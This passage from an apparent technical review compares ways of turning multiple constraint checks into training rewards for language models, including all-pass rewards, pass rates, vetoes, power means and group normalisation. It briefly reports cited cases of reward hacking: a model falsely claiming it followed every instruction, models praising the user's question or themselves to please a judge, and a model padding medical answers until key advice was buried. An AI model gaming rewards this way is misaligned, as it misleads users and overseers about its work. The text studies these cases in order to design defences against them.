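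| Constraints met | k = 0.5 each, K ≈ −0.76 | k = 1/3 each, K = 0 | k = 0.2 each, K ≈ 2.81 | All-pass reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Two | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a steady policy always meets exactly two of three constraints, while an erratic one meets all three two-thirds of the time and none otherwise. Both have a pass rate of 2/3. The erratic policy averages 0.67 in every column of the table, while the steady one averages 0.81, 0.67, 0.51 or 0, depending on the column. The steady policy scores higher if k is 0.5 and lower if k is 0.2.

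The multiplicative form slowly approaches the all-pass reward as the kᵢ shrink towards zero. With three constraints, even when a single success is worth 0.01, two successes are worth about 0.10. The all-pass reward is not a member of the family, because it violates preferential independence and therefore utility independence.

Checking utility independence takes more questions for pass-or-fail constraints than for other attributes. Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, also from 1974, shortens the check to as many assumptions as there are attributes. Each assumption concerns either a trade-off between two attributes or gambles on a single attribute. Keeney applied the method to a six-attribute decision about Mexico City's airports.

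Those questions are not sufficient when each constraint has only two levels. For example, a user might value meeting none, one, two or three constraints at 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. Meeting another constraint is always an improvement, and trade-offs between any two constraints never depend on the third, so the shortcut detects no problem. But the user's preference between X (an even chance of meeting both of two constraints or neither) and Y (meeting exactly one of them) depends on the third constraint. If the response fails the third, X averages 0.4 and Y gets 0.2, but if it meets the third, X averages 0.6 and Y gets 0.8. Given the values for one and three successes, the multiplicative form would require 0.51 for two, not 0.8. To catch this, the designer has to ask about gambles on pairs of constraints.

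### A utility for every subset

A single K also makes every pair of constraints interact in the same direction, which rules out many ordinary preferences. The user who reads French easily and English slowly is one example. These utilities fit that user's preferences:

| Constraints the summary meets | Utility |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Source only (B) | 0.1 |
| Length only (C) | 0.3 |
| Language only | 0.4 |
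| Length and source | 0.4 |
| Length and language (A) | 0.6 |
| Language and source | 0.8 |
| All three (D) | 1 |

No weighted sum can represent this ranking, but a table of utilities can, because it has a separate entry for each subset of constraints. Decision analysts have studied this approach under the name "performance targets". A person is target-oriented if their utility depends only on which targets an outcome meets. *Non-additive multi-attribute fuzzy target-oriented decision analysis* (Yan, Huynh and colleagues, 2013) traces this definition to Bordley and Kirkwood's *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* (2004). With n targets there are 2ⁿ subsets. After setting the utility of meeting none to 0 and of meeting all to 1, the analyst still has to find 2ⁿ − 2 values, which is six for three targets and 254 for eight.

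Bordley and Kirkwood relate some target-oriented preferences to reliability engineering. A system with its parts in series fails when any part fails, much as a response fails under the all-pass rule when it misses any constraint. A system with its parts in parallel works as long as one part works, like a recipe that only needs to give temperatures in one of two units. The way engineers think about failure can therefore help a designer elicit a user's preferences.

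The table becomes easier to read when we separate the value of each constraint from the interactions. The interaction of two constraints is the utility of meeting both minus the utilities of meeting each alone. For language and source it is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so each makes the other more valuable. For length and language it is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, because brevity matters less in a language the user reads easily. Length and source don't interact, since 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0. Let l, f and s be 1 if the summary is short, is in French and names its source, and 0 otherwise. The whole table is then

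U = 0.3l + 0.4f + 0.1s − 0.1lf + 0.3fs.

This is an example of the multilinear form, which has one term for each subset of constraints. Yan and colleagues give the coefficient of the term for a subset A as the sum of (−1)^(|A|−|B|) μ(B) over all subsets B of A, where |A| is the number of constraints in A and μ(B) is the utility of meeting exactly the constraints in B. For three constraints, the coefficient of the full set is the utility of meeting all three, minus the utilities of the three pairs, plus those of the single constraints. In this example it is 1 − (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.4) + (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0, so the formula needs no term for all three together. By contrast, the all-pass reward has a coefficient of 1 for the full set and 0 for every other subset.

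A fuzzy measure assigns a value to every subset of a set, and never a lower value when the subset grows. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) explains that scores built on these measures can represent interactions from redundancy to synergy, which weighted averages cannot.

### When the checks are uncertain too

In many business decisions, the targets themselves are uncertain. A company developing a product may want to beat its competitors on cost, quality and features without knowing what they will offer. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) shows that, for a single uncertain target, the usual axioms of expected utility are equivalent in practice to choosing the action most likely to meet it. Vague instructions also set uncertain targets. If a user asks for a "short" summary without giving a limit, a 120-word summary has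 some probability of being short enough.

When the user values only complete success, the designer needs the probability that a response meets every constraint, and the separate probabilities don't determine it. Suppose a classifier gives a response a 0.7 chance of meeting each of two constraints. The chance of meeting both is 0.49 if the two results are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. Yan and colleagues treat multiplying the probabilities and taking the smallest one as versions of the same model. The two methods agree when every result is 0 or 1, but here they give 0.49 and 0.7. Taking the smallest is correct only if the failures overlap as much as possible.

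*Decision Making with Multiattribute Performance Targets* (Tsetlin and Winkler, 2007) analyses when more dependence between results raises or lowers expected utility. For two constraints, this depends on the sign of the coefficient of p₁₂. With its pass probabilities fixed, a policy does better when its successes occur together if k₁ + k₂ is below 1, and when they occur apart if k₁ + k₂ is above 1.

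In *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* (2006), Tsetlin and Winkler show that some utility functions over several attributes have no target-oriented equivalent, although a bounded utility function that never decreases always has one when there is only one attribute. A list of pass-or-fail checks is already in target form, so this problem arises earlier, when a designer turns graded qualities such as clarity and depth into checks.

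### Keeping the number of questions down

Users won't answer 254 questions about gambles, so designers with long lists of constraints need a simpler form. Abdellaoui and Gonzales report that Keeney and Raiffa recommend considering only the additive and multiplicative forms when there are four or more attributes. Yan and colleagues use a measure with a single interaction parameter λ, which satisfies the same equation as Keeney's K and so also requires all interactions to go in the same direction.

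The designer can also keep interactions between pairs of constraints and drop those among larger groups. For twelve constraints, this leaves 12 single terms and 66 pair terms, instead of 4,095 terms in all. The designer can shorten the list further by starting with a sum and adding product terms only for constraints that users are known to want together or as alternatives. Standard training algorithms work unchanged because the result is still one number for each response.

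## Requiring every constraint, and softer versions of that rule

A designer who places no value on partial success can skip the questions about gambles and use the all-pass reward. This reward suits tasks in which one failure makes the whole response useless. For example, a program that doesn't compile is useless to someone who needs to run it, however clear its comments are. The all-pass reward suits the running example less well, because a French summary of 104 words still gives the user most of what they asked for.

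### Product, minimum and threshold

When every check is pass-or-fail, multiplying the results or taking the smallest gives the all-pass reward, but this no longer holds when checks return scores between 0 and 1. Suppose A now mentions "a newspaper report" without saying which one, B is partly in French, and the length check gives B partial credit because it is only moderately too long.

| Summary | Length | Language | Source | Average | Product | Minimum |
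|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The average and the product rank A first. The minimum ranks B first because B's worst score is higher than A's. For an all-pass reward, the designer must choose a threshold that turns scores into passes and fails. With a threshold of 0.5, both summaries get 0, while with a threshold of 0.25, B gets 1 and A gets 0.

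The product makes sense when the scores are probabilities. If A has chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 of meeting the three constraints, its chance of meeting all of them is 0.16, provided the verdicts are independent. Overlapping checks break independence. If the designer lists "name the source" and "say where the information comes from" as two constraints, and each response scores the same on both, A's product drops to 0.03 and B moves ahead. Listing a constraint twice doesn't change the minimum.

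The minimum suits scores that measure quality, in tasks where the weakest aspect limits the value of the whole. Its drawback is that improving any other aspect doesn't raise the reward. As long as A's source score is 0.2, raising its language score from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves the reward unchanged, although the improved summary dominates the old one.

Comparing scores across constraints also requires the judge to use the same scale for each. If a judge marks tone harshly and format generously, the tone score will nearly always be the minimum. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured how far a judge's average score for responses that meet a criterion exceeds its average for those that don't. On a log-odds scale, the gap averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria. Converting the scores to pass or fail is a poor remedy because it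 creates many ties. When Fan and colleagues ranked responses by summed scores from the judge Mistral-7B, raw scores gave an entirely correct order for 75% of the groups in one dataset, compared with 31% for pass-or-fail scores.

### How rarely a full pass occurs

If a policy meets each of ten constraints half the time, independently, then on average one response in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 meets all ten. The chance that a group of eight responses contains at least one full pass is 1 − (1023/1024)⁸, or about 0.8%. In the other 99.2% of groups, every response gets an all-pass reward of zero, so the policy doesn't change. An even chance of at least one full pass would require about 710 responses to the same prompt. With groups of eight, the policy would have to meet each constraint about 78% of the time for an even chance.

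Lists of this length are realistic. AgentIF, a benchmark drawn from 50 real applications of AI agents, averages 11.9 constraints per instruction, according to *LSRIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026). *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs* (2026) adopts the design principle that rewards for group-relative training should vary whenever responses in a group differ in quality.

Under the all-pass reward, the incentive to improve on one constraint also depends on how often the others succeed, so it is weak early in training and strong near the end. For independent constraints with success probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected reward is p₁p₂…pₙ, so a small increase in p₁ is multiplied by p₂…pₙ. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a more general version of this formula. In the example with ten constraints, the multiplier is 1/512, compared with 1/10 under the pass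 rate. When the other nine constraints each succeed 95% of the time, the all-pass multiplier is 0.63.

### What a few wrong verdicts do

Suppose each of ten checks independently gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time. The probability that all ten verdicts are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a response that meets every constraint gets a reward of 0 about 40% of the time.

If the policy meets each constraint half the time, about 40% of the responses that earn a 1 have failed at least one constraint. A response that fails exactly one gets a 1 only about 3% of the time, because that check must err and the other nine must not, but such responses are ten times as common as responses that fail none. Under the pass rate, each wrong verdict shifts the score by only a tenth.

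Checks of style and meaning can be less accurate than this. In a comparison on 1,800 verdicts, Ren and colleagues' trained classifier marked as met 84% of the constraints that human annotators considered met. If its errors were independent, only 59% of responses that meet three such constraints would pass all three checks.

Random errors partly average out over a long training run, but systematic ones do not. For example, IFEval's check for closing lines always rejected bold type, so a response with a bold closing line would earn nothing under the all-pass rule, even if it met every other constraint.

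### Between the average and the minimum

The power mean provides a gradual route from the average to the minimum. For scores x₁ to xₙ it is

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result becomes the geometric mean (the nth root of the product), and as p goes to minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. With the graded scores above, A still leads B by 0.42 to 0.39 at p = −1, but B leads by 0.36 to 0.33 at p = −2. Choosing p means judging how much a strong score should make up for a weak one, so the designer needs evidence from users, as when choosing weights.

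When p is zero or negative, a single score of 0 makes the whole reward 0. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which trains a model to rank lists of items, uses a weighted geometric mean and avoids this problem by raising zero scores to a small positive floor. With pass-or-fail checks, equal weights and a floor of 0.01, summaries that meet none, one, two or three constraints get 0.01, 0.05, 0.22 and 1. A then beats B and C again, and meeting all three constraints is still worth much more than meeting two. Under group-relative training, this rule has the same effect as Keeney's multiplicative form with a positive K, because the training removes any constant shift or rescaling of the rewards.

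*OneTrans-GSR* also rescales the scores on each objective to the same range within every group, so a trivial difference on one objective can count as much as a large difference on another. According to the paper, the geometric mean guarantees neither improvement on every objective nor a result that no alternative dominates.

*MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the minimum to select preference pairs for DPO. At each turn of a conversation, it samples eight replies, and a judge model scores each one for task progress and emotional quality. The reply with the highest minimum becomes the chosen response, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response. The sum of the two scores breaks ties. If the two minima differ by less than 0.25, the turn produces no pair. The original pass-or-fail summaries would produce no pair because A, B and C all have a minimum of 0, even though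 the tie-breaker would put A first.

In emotional support conversations, the average of the weaker score rose from 0.37 to 0.64 after this training. The task score rose from 0.53 to 0.72, and the emotional quality score rose from 0.47 to 0.71. In price negotiations, the weaker score rose from 0.583 to 0.657.

The gain was larger and lasted longer when the starting model was more unbalanced. In whole emotional-support conversations with a simulated user, the advantage in the weaker score was 0.235 on the first turn and averaged 0.145 over ten turns. The negotiating model started out fairly balanced, and its advantage shrank from 0.077 on the first turn to an average of 0.001 over eight turns.

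These results don't establish that the minimum is better than the sum, because Tu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on pairs ranked by the sum. Since both scores rose a lot in the support conversations, ranking by the sum might have produced much of the same gain. The same judge model supplied the scores for training and testing, so part of the improvement may be specific to how that model scores responses.

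### Adding log-probabilities

A sum can act as a conjunction if its terms are logarithms of probabilities, since adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) applies this to reward models, which are trained on people's choices between pairs of responses and learn to score them. The standard approach was to train one reward model for each property and add their raw outputs.

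Reward models of this kind usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, people prefer a response with reward r to a reference response with reward r_ref with probability σ(r − r_ref), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Wang and colleagues count a response as good on a property if people would prefer it to the reference. They then give it the reward

log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙ,ref).

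If the judgements on different properties are independent for a given prompt and response, this is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on all of them.

Their worked example compares two responses on two properties. The balanced response beats the reference 90% of the time on each property, while the lopsided one beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards are equal because the log-odds sum to 4.39 in both cases. But the products of the win probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced response gets the higher transformed reward.

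The choice of reference matters because the reward is roughly linear below it and almost flat above it. Wang and colleagues used a canned refusal as the reference for harmlessness and the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's responses as the reference for helpfulness. They then trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The transformed sum did better at every strength of that penalty, while models trained on the raw sum usually did badly on one of the two properties.

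The logarithm has no lower limit, so a response that certainly fails a hard check would get a reward of minus infinity. Taking the logarithm can also change how policies rank, though not how single responses rank. Suppose half of one policy's responses have a 0.81 chance of being good on everything and the other half have a 0.01 chance, while all of another policy's responses have a 0.3 chance. The first policy produces more fully good responses, 41% against 30%, but its average logarithm is lower, −2.41 against −1.20. Wang and colleagues derived the logarithm for training with a penalty for departing from the starting model. A designer who wants only the highest rate of fully good responses would average the product itself.

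### Gates and vetoes

Another way to soften the all-pass rule is to make only some constraints mandatory. Hugging Face's *Rubrics* describes components for this in OpenEnv, a framework for reinforcement-learning environments. WeightedSum adds scores with fixed weights. Gate returns 0 if a score is below a threshold and otherwise returns the score unchanged. Sequential runs its checks in order and, if one returns 0, returns 0 and skips the rest. RubricList and RubricDict let the designer pick a different scoring rule for each situation, such as each game, but don't combine scores.

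In one of the documentation's examples, code that doesn't compile gets 0. Code that compiles gets 0.7 times the share of tests it passes, plus up to 0.3 for style. Tidy code that compiles but passes no tests therefore gets 0.3, like the neatly formatted wrong answers in mathematics. Another example adds a gate that requires at least half the tests to pass. This removes the 0.3 reward for code that fails every test, but it creates a jump: a tidy program gets 0 if it passes 49% of the tests and 0.65 if it passes 50%. A policy whose programs all pass fewer than half the tests gets no credit for progress.

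A veto multiplies an ordinary reward by the results of the mandatory checks. *CARE* (2026) uses the formula

reward = r × s₁ × … × sₘ,

where r is the usual score and each s is 1 or 0 on a check for a way of gaming the reward. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer faithfully about images, similarly gives weighted partial credit for desirable features and withdraws it when the response falls into a listed pitfall. Wrong verdicts on mandatory checks are costly. If five vetoes each reject 2% of acceptable responses, independently, about 10% of acceptable responses get 0.

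Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, combined several such rules to train a 30-billion-parameter model on creative and emotional tasks. In early runs, the model learned to exploit particular criteria. They then added a check that gives a score of zero to any response that praises the user's question or its own quality. They report that sudden spikes in reward stopped and training could run longer.

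Their framework also includes saturation, which reduces the return from further gains on a criterion once its score passes a threshold. They describe it in words, and a simple version would replace a score x with min(x, 0.8). This limits how far excellent style can make up for poor content, but a cap set too low gives good and excellent work the same score. The framework can also stretch differences among high scores, which has the opposite effect. Saturation does nothing for a single pass-or-fail check, whose score already stops at 1.

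The trained model gained an average of 5.2 points over seven benchmarks, but its IFEval score fell from 83.6 to 81.7. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found that the model scored lower than its base model on IFEval and on IFBench, another test of instruction following. Huang and colleagues also changed the data selection and the order of training, so the average gain doesn't measure what the vetoes or saturation contributed.

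### All-or-nothing blocks

A designer can instead divide the constraints into blocks, apply the all-pass rule within each block and add up the blocks' credit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses between two and five blocks, each weighted by the total weight of its criteria. If length and language form one block and the source another, A gets 2/3, B gets 1/3 and C gets 0. C loses the credit for its length because it fails the language check in the same block. Each block also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, medical advice delays urgent care.

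The paper tested the method on medical consultations. When the reward was a weighted sum, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write answers four times as long, full of minor points that earned credit and sometimes buried the key advice. A judge model scored the answers against physician-written criteria that were not used in training.

| Reward used in training | Score on physicians' criteria |
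|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing blocks | 34.9 |
| Rewritten blocks with failure clauses | 36.8 |
| Rewritten blocks with graded credit | 36.3 |
| One all-or-nothing block | 36.9 |

Grouping the same criteria into blocks, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. Graded credit for each block did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so strictness doesn't explain the improvement. In all the better rewards, no criterion earns points on its own. These rewards still left the model well below its starting score, and with several blocks it could still earn more by adding material to satisfy another block. Using a single block also had a drawback, because in about two thirds of the sampled groups, every response received the same reward.

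### Constraints with an order or a condition

Some instructions have parts that depend on each other, such as "first give the answer, then explain it" or "if the article is about finance, add a table". Ren and colleagues arrange the constraints in a tree and use a different rule for each kind of branch.

For parallel constraints, which must all hold together, the reward is the average of their results. This is the ordinary pass rate, although the instruction itself demands a conjunction. For m constraints in sequence, the reward is

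(λ^f₁ a₁ + … + λ^fₘ aₘ)/m,

where aⱼ is the result of step j, fⱼ is the number of earlier steps that the response did not fully satisfy, and λ is a penalty factor between 0 and 1. For a condition, only the branch that applies counts. The rules can be nested, with the result of one branch feeding into the next.

In the paper's worked example, a response doesn't begin with the required word "READY" but completes two later steps. With λ = 0.5, each of those steps earns half credit, so the sequence scores (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33. The response also meets both constraints in the finance branch, which scores 1, and breaks a separate rule about commas, which scores 0. The average of these three scores is 0.44. A plain average over the six constraints that apply would be 0.67, and the all-pass reward would be 0.

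Part of the difference comes from weights that nobody chose explicitly. The comma rule counts for a third of the total because it stands alone, while each step in the sequence counts for at most a ninth. Moving a constraint to another branch would change its weight even if its importance to the user stayed the same.

The order matters as much as the grouping. The table shows how the original pass-or-fail summaries score under several of these rules. The sequences use λ = 0.5, and the vetoes act on the pass rate as the reward.

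| Rule | A (1, 1, 0) | B (0, 0, 1) | C (1, 0, 0) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | A, then B and C tied |
| All-pass, product or minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | All tied |
| Veto on language | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | A, then B and C tied |
| Veto on source | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | B, then A and C tied |
| Length and language as one block | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Sequence: length, language, source | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.33 | A, C, B |
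| Sequence: source, language, length | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.08 | A and B tied, then C |

B ranks first under a veto on the source and last when the source is the final step in a sequence. If the source comes first in the sequence, A and B tie at λ = 0.5, and any smaller value would put B ahead. A sequence suits these summaries only if later constraints lose value when earlier ones fail. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) lets the designer represent such dependencies more selectively, with a graph for each prompt that adjusts a criterion's score according to the criteria it depends on.

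Ren and colleagues trained six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and IFEval scores rose by 2.4 to 25.2 points. Those gains also reflect new training data, so to isolate the effect of the reward, they trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the same data with a plain average over all constraints. On IFEval, the model scored 61.7 before training, 67.6 with the plain average and 71.5 with the structured reward. On a second benchmark, CFBench, the scores were 36, 42 and 47. The structured rules therefore account for about four of the ten points gained on IFEval.

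The penalty factor made a similar difference in another 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 78.4 on IFEval with λ = 0.3, 79.7 with λ = 0.5, 77.4 with λ = 0.7, and 75.0 with λ = 1, which removes the penalty. These experiments support taking order and conditions into account when an instruction contains them, but they compare the structured reward only with averages, not with an all-pass reward.

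## What language-model training shows about partial credit and all-pass rewards

The most direct way to compare the two rules is to train the same model twice on the same prompts and change only the reward. Four research groups have done this and measured how often the model satisfied every constraint. By that measure, the all-pass reward did better than the pass rate in two studies, about the same in a third, and slightly worse in the fourth.

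### Checklists for conversations

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta, to follow complex instructions. One fine-tuned model wrote a checklist for each training prompt, and another judged the responses against it. The researchers compared the all-pass reward, the pass-rate reward and a hybrid that averages the two. They tested the trained models on 1,645 conversations with human-written checklists, using OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. These checklists average six to ten items, depending on the category.

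The table gives the percentage of responses that met every item. In the system-prompt category, the instructions come from the developer who deploys the model.

| Reward used in training | Single-turn | Multi-turn | System prompt | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-pass | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
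| Pass rate | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-pass reward beat the pass rate by 4.5 points on average, but some of the other figures look wrong. The three hybrid scores average 52.8, not the reported 55.7, so the hybrid may have come last. The pass-rate model apparently lost 11 points on single-turn prompts and gained 13 on multi-turn ones. Every other model in the paper scores higher on single-turn prompts, so the pass-rate model's single-turn and multi-turn scores may be swapped. If they are, the all-pass reward leads in all three categories.

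He and colleagues call the comparison preliminary and suggest that wrong verdicts on single items add noise to the pass rate. A wrong verdict can also make a response that satisfies every item lose its all-pass reward, but when a response fails several items, a wrong verdict on one of them changes only its pass rate.

Protection against gaming may also explain part of the gap. In early runs, the model learned to raise its score from the judge by claiming in its responses that it had followed every instruction. He et al. therefore added two items to every checklist, one against such self-evaluation and one against responses that break off mid-sentence. A response that fails one of these items loses the whole reward under the all-pass rule, but only a tenth of it under the pass rate if the checklist has ten items.

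### Unit tests for programs

Code allows a test without a judge model, because a computer can run each program and check its output. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) treated each unit test as a constraint. They trained three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 programming problems, sampling 16 programs per problem, and tested them on 403 others. They also trained one of the models with a second algorithm, RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in the group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

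The table shows the percentage of test problems for which a model wrote a fully correct program, either in a single attempt or in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Model and algorithm | All-pass, 1 attempt | Pass rate, 1 attempt | All-pass, 16 attempts | Pass rate, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
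| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one attempt, models trained on the pass rate and on the all-pass reward score nearly the same, except on Qwen3-4B. With 16 attempts, the models trained on the all-pass reward score about two points higher in every row. Rewarding the pass rate sped up early learning when the DeepSeek model was trained with GRPO, but the advantage faded.

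The pass rate often gave partial credit. In groups where rewards differed, 47% of the rewards lay strictly between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which none of the model's 16 programs was fully correct, obtained a correct program for each from a stronger model, and checked whether one small pass-rate update made that program more likely. The update had almost no effect, because different programs in the same group often pushed the model in opposite directions.

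One of the problems asks for a matrix in which each entry is the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. A brute-force program that divides enormous integers passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program needed less work to become correct, but it passed fewer tests because of a logical error, so it would receive a lower reward based on pass rate.

Li and colleagues asked a judge model to compare the failed programs with the correct one for each of the 392 problems. On 57% of the problems, the pass-rate update encouraged at least one program with an unpromising approach and discouraged at least one that needed only a small fix. The 57% figure may be too high, because Li and colleagues told the judge to count any core algorithm different from the correct program's as unpromising, and some of those algorithms could also lead to a correct program.

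These results may not carry over to ordinary instructions. All the tests for a program check a single requirement, that the program be correct, so a program that passes 84% of them may be useless. But if an instruction asks for a short summary in French that names its source, a summary that lacks only the source is already useful, and adding the source doesn't require a new approach.

### The same models and data, with opposite results

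Zhang and colleagues assembled about 17,000 prompts with an average of seven constraints each and used them to train three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. In 17 of 21 comparisons, models trained with the pass-rate reward satisfied every constraint more often than those trained with the all-pass reward. The average advantage over all 21 was 0.7 points. *Rubrics to Tokens* describes training the same three models on the same prompts with both rewards. There, the all-pass reward did better in 9 of 12 comparisons, and its average lead was 2.2 points.

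Three benchmarks appear in both papers. The table gives the pass-rate model's score minus the all-pass model's score, in percentage points.

| Study and benchmark | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, IFEval | +1.5 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| *Rubrics to Tokens*, IFEval | −8.0 | −1.1 | +1.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, IFBench | +1.3 | +0.5 | +2.8 |
| *Rubrics to Tokens*, IFBench | −0.3 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
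| Zhang and colleagues, MulDimIF | +1.3 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| *Rubrics to Tokens*, MulDimIF | −9.9 | −2.7 | +0.1 |

The two largest gaps in *Rubrics to Tokens* come from a Llama run in which pass-rate training became unstable and the accuracy of the sampled responses fell sharply. With the Llama results excluded, the all-pass reward still leads in six of the eight remaining comparisons.

The two studies used different training software and different versions of the judge model. They may also have normalised rewards differently. *Rubrics to Tokens* uses GRPO, which normalises over the group of responses to one prompt, while Zhang and colleagues adapted their method from an algorithm that normalises over a whole batch of prompts.

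Chance could also explain gaps of this size. Zhang and colleagues averaged five evaluations of each trained model, which reduces the noise from testing but doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. For small models and lists of about seven constraints, the choice between the two rules seems to matter less than other training details.

### What normalisation does to the reward

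One of those details is the step that turns rewards into advantages. Suppose a group contains two responses, one that meets no constraints and one that meets a single constraint. GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. If the second response meets two constraints instead, the advantages don't change, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls this loss of information reward collapse.

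The same step can turn a trivial difference into a large update. If seven responses each meet five of ten constraints and an eighth meets six, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had met all ten. The update is just as large if the judge passed the sixth constraint by mistake. Under the all-pass reward, all eight responses would get zero and the mistake would have no effect, which is consistent with He and colleagues' suggestion about noise.

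*GDPO* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead normalises each reward separately within the group before adding the results, and then rescales the sums over the whole batch. In the two-response example, the advantages before the final rescaling are −1 and +1 when the responses differ on one constraint, and −2 and +2 when they differ on two. In a tool-calling task, models trained this way scored higher on both format and correctness than models trained with GRPO.

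Normalising each reward separately also changes its weight. If a fraction p of the group meets a constraint, the standard deviation of that constraint's results is √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it multiplies the constraint's weight by 1/√(p(1 − p)). A constraint that only one response in 16 meets, or that only one in 16 fails, gets about twice the weight of one that half of them meet.

The four summaries from the running example show the effect. Only B fails the length check, while two summaries fail each of the other checks.

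| Response | Satisfaction vector | Advantage, pass rate with GRPO | Advantage, *GDPO* before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | +0.30 | +0.58 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | −0.90 | −1.73 |
| C | (1, 0, 0) | −0.90 | −1.42 |
| D | (1, 1, 1) | +1.51 | +2.58 |

C now ranks above B instead of tying with it, because length was the easiest constraint for this group. In a group where the source was the easiest constraint, the method would penalise a missing source more heavily. The method therefore breaks ties according to the policy's current strengths and weaknesses, not the user's preferences.

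Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, kept the pass-rate reward and addressed other effects of normalisation. A group in which every response meets every constraint and a group in which every response meets none both produce advantages of zero. The method therefore adds a second advantage that doesn't depend on the group. For a response with pass rate r on a prompt with C constraints, it is

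δ = 2√C (r − 0.5).

With four constraints, δ is +2 for a full pass, +1 for three out of four and −2 for none. A bounded curve then limits both kinds of advantage and makes negative ones count for more than positive ones. This idea comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh losses against gains. The final advantage is 20% the fixed measure and 80% the usual group comparison. The method also samples each group at several temperatures, which control randomness, so that the responses differ more.

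The fixed measure can reinforce a shared mistake. If every response in a group meets the same three constraints and fails the fourth, δ is positive, so the update makes all of them more likely. Standard GRPO would leave the policy unchanged in this case.

Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues trained two models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, on 3,000 prompts with one to six constraints each. With eight responses per group, their full method raised complete satisfaction on three benchmarks by 1.7 to 4.2 points over GRPO for Gemma-2-2B and by 0.2 to 1.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B. A version without the mixed temperatures did slightly better than the full method on all six measures. With four responses per group, mixing temperatures alone matched or beat GRPO on all six. The abstract reports a gain of up to 5.0% for Llama, but the largest gain in the detailed results is 4.0 points for any variant and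 2.0 for the full method.

### Fixed weights and easy constraints

A weighted sum with fixed weights also tends to teach some constraints much sooner than others. If a model meets a constraint with probability p and training adjusts the log-odds of success, each adjustment is proportional to w·p(1 − p), where w is the constraint's weight. At equal weights, a constraint that the model meets half the time improves about five times as fast as one it meets 5% of the time. If the two compete, as a tight word limit and a requirement for ten sources do, progress on the easy one can make the model meet the hard one even less often.

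Language models have shown this kind of uneven progress in training. Zhang and colleagues found that, under the pass-rate reward, a model mastered a few problems quickly while its accuracy on others kept fluctuating, even late in training. The models that Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues trained improved most on format, punctuation and length, and much less on constraints that depend on knowledge, such as writing in a given language. Missing knowledge may be the main cause for these models, since no weighting can reward a response that the model never produces.

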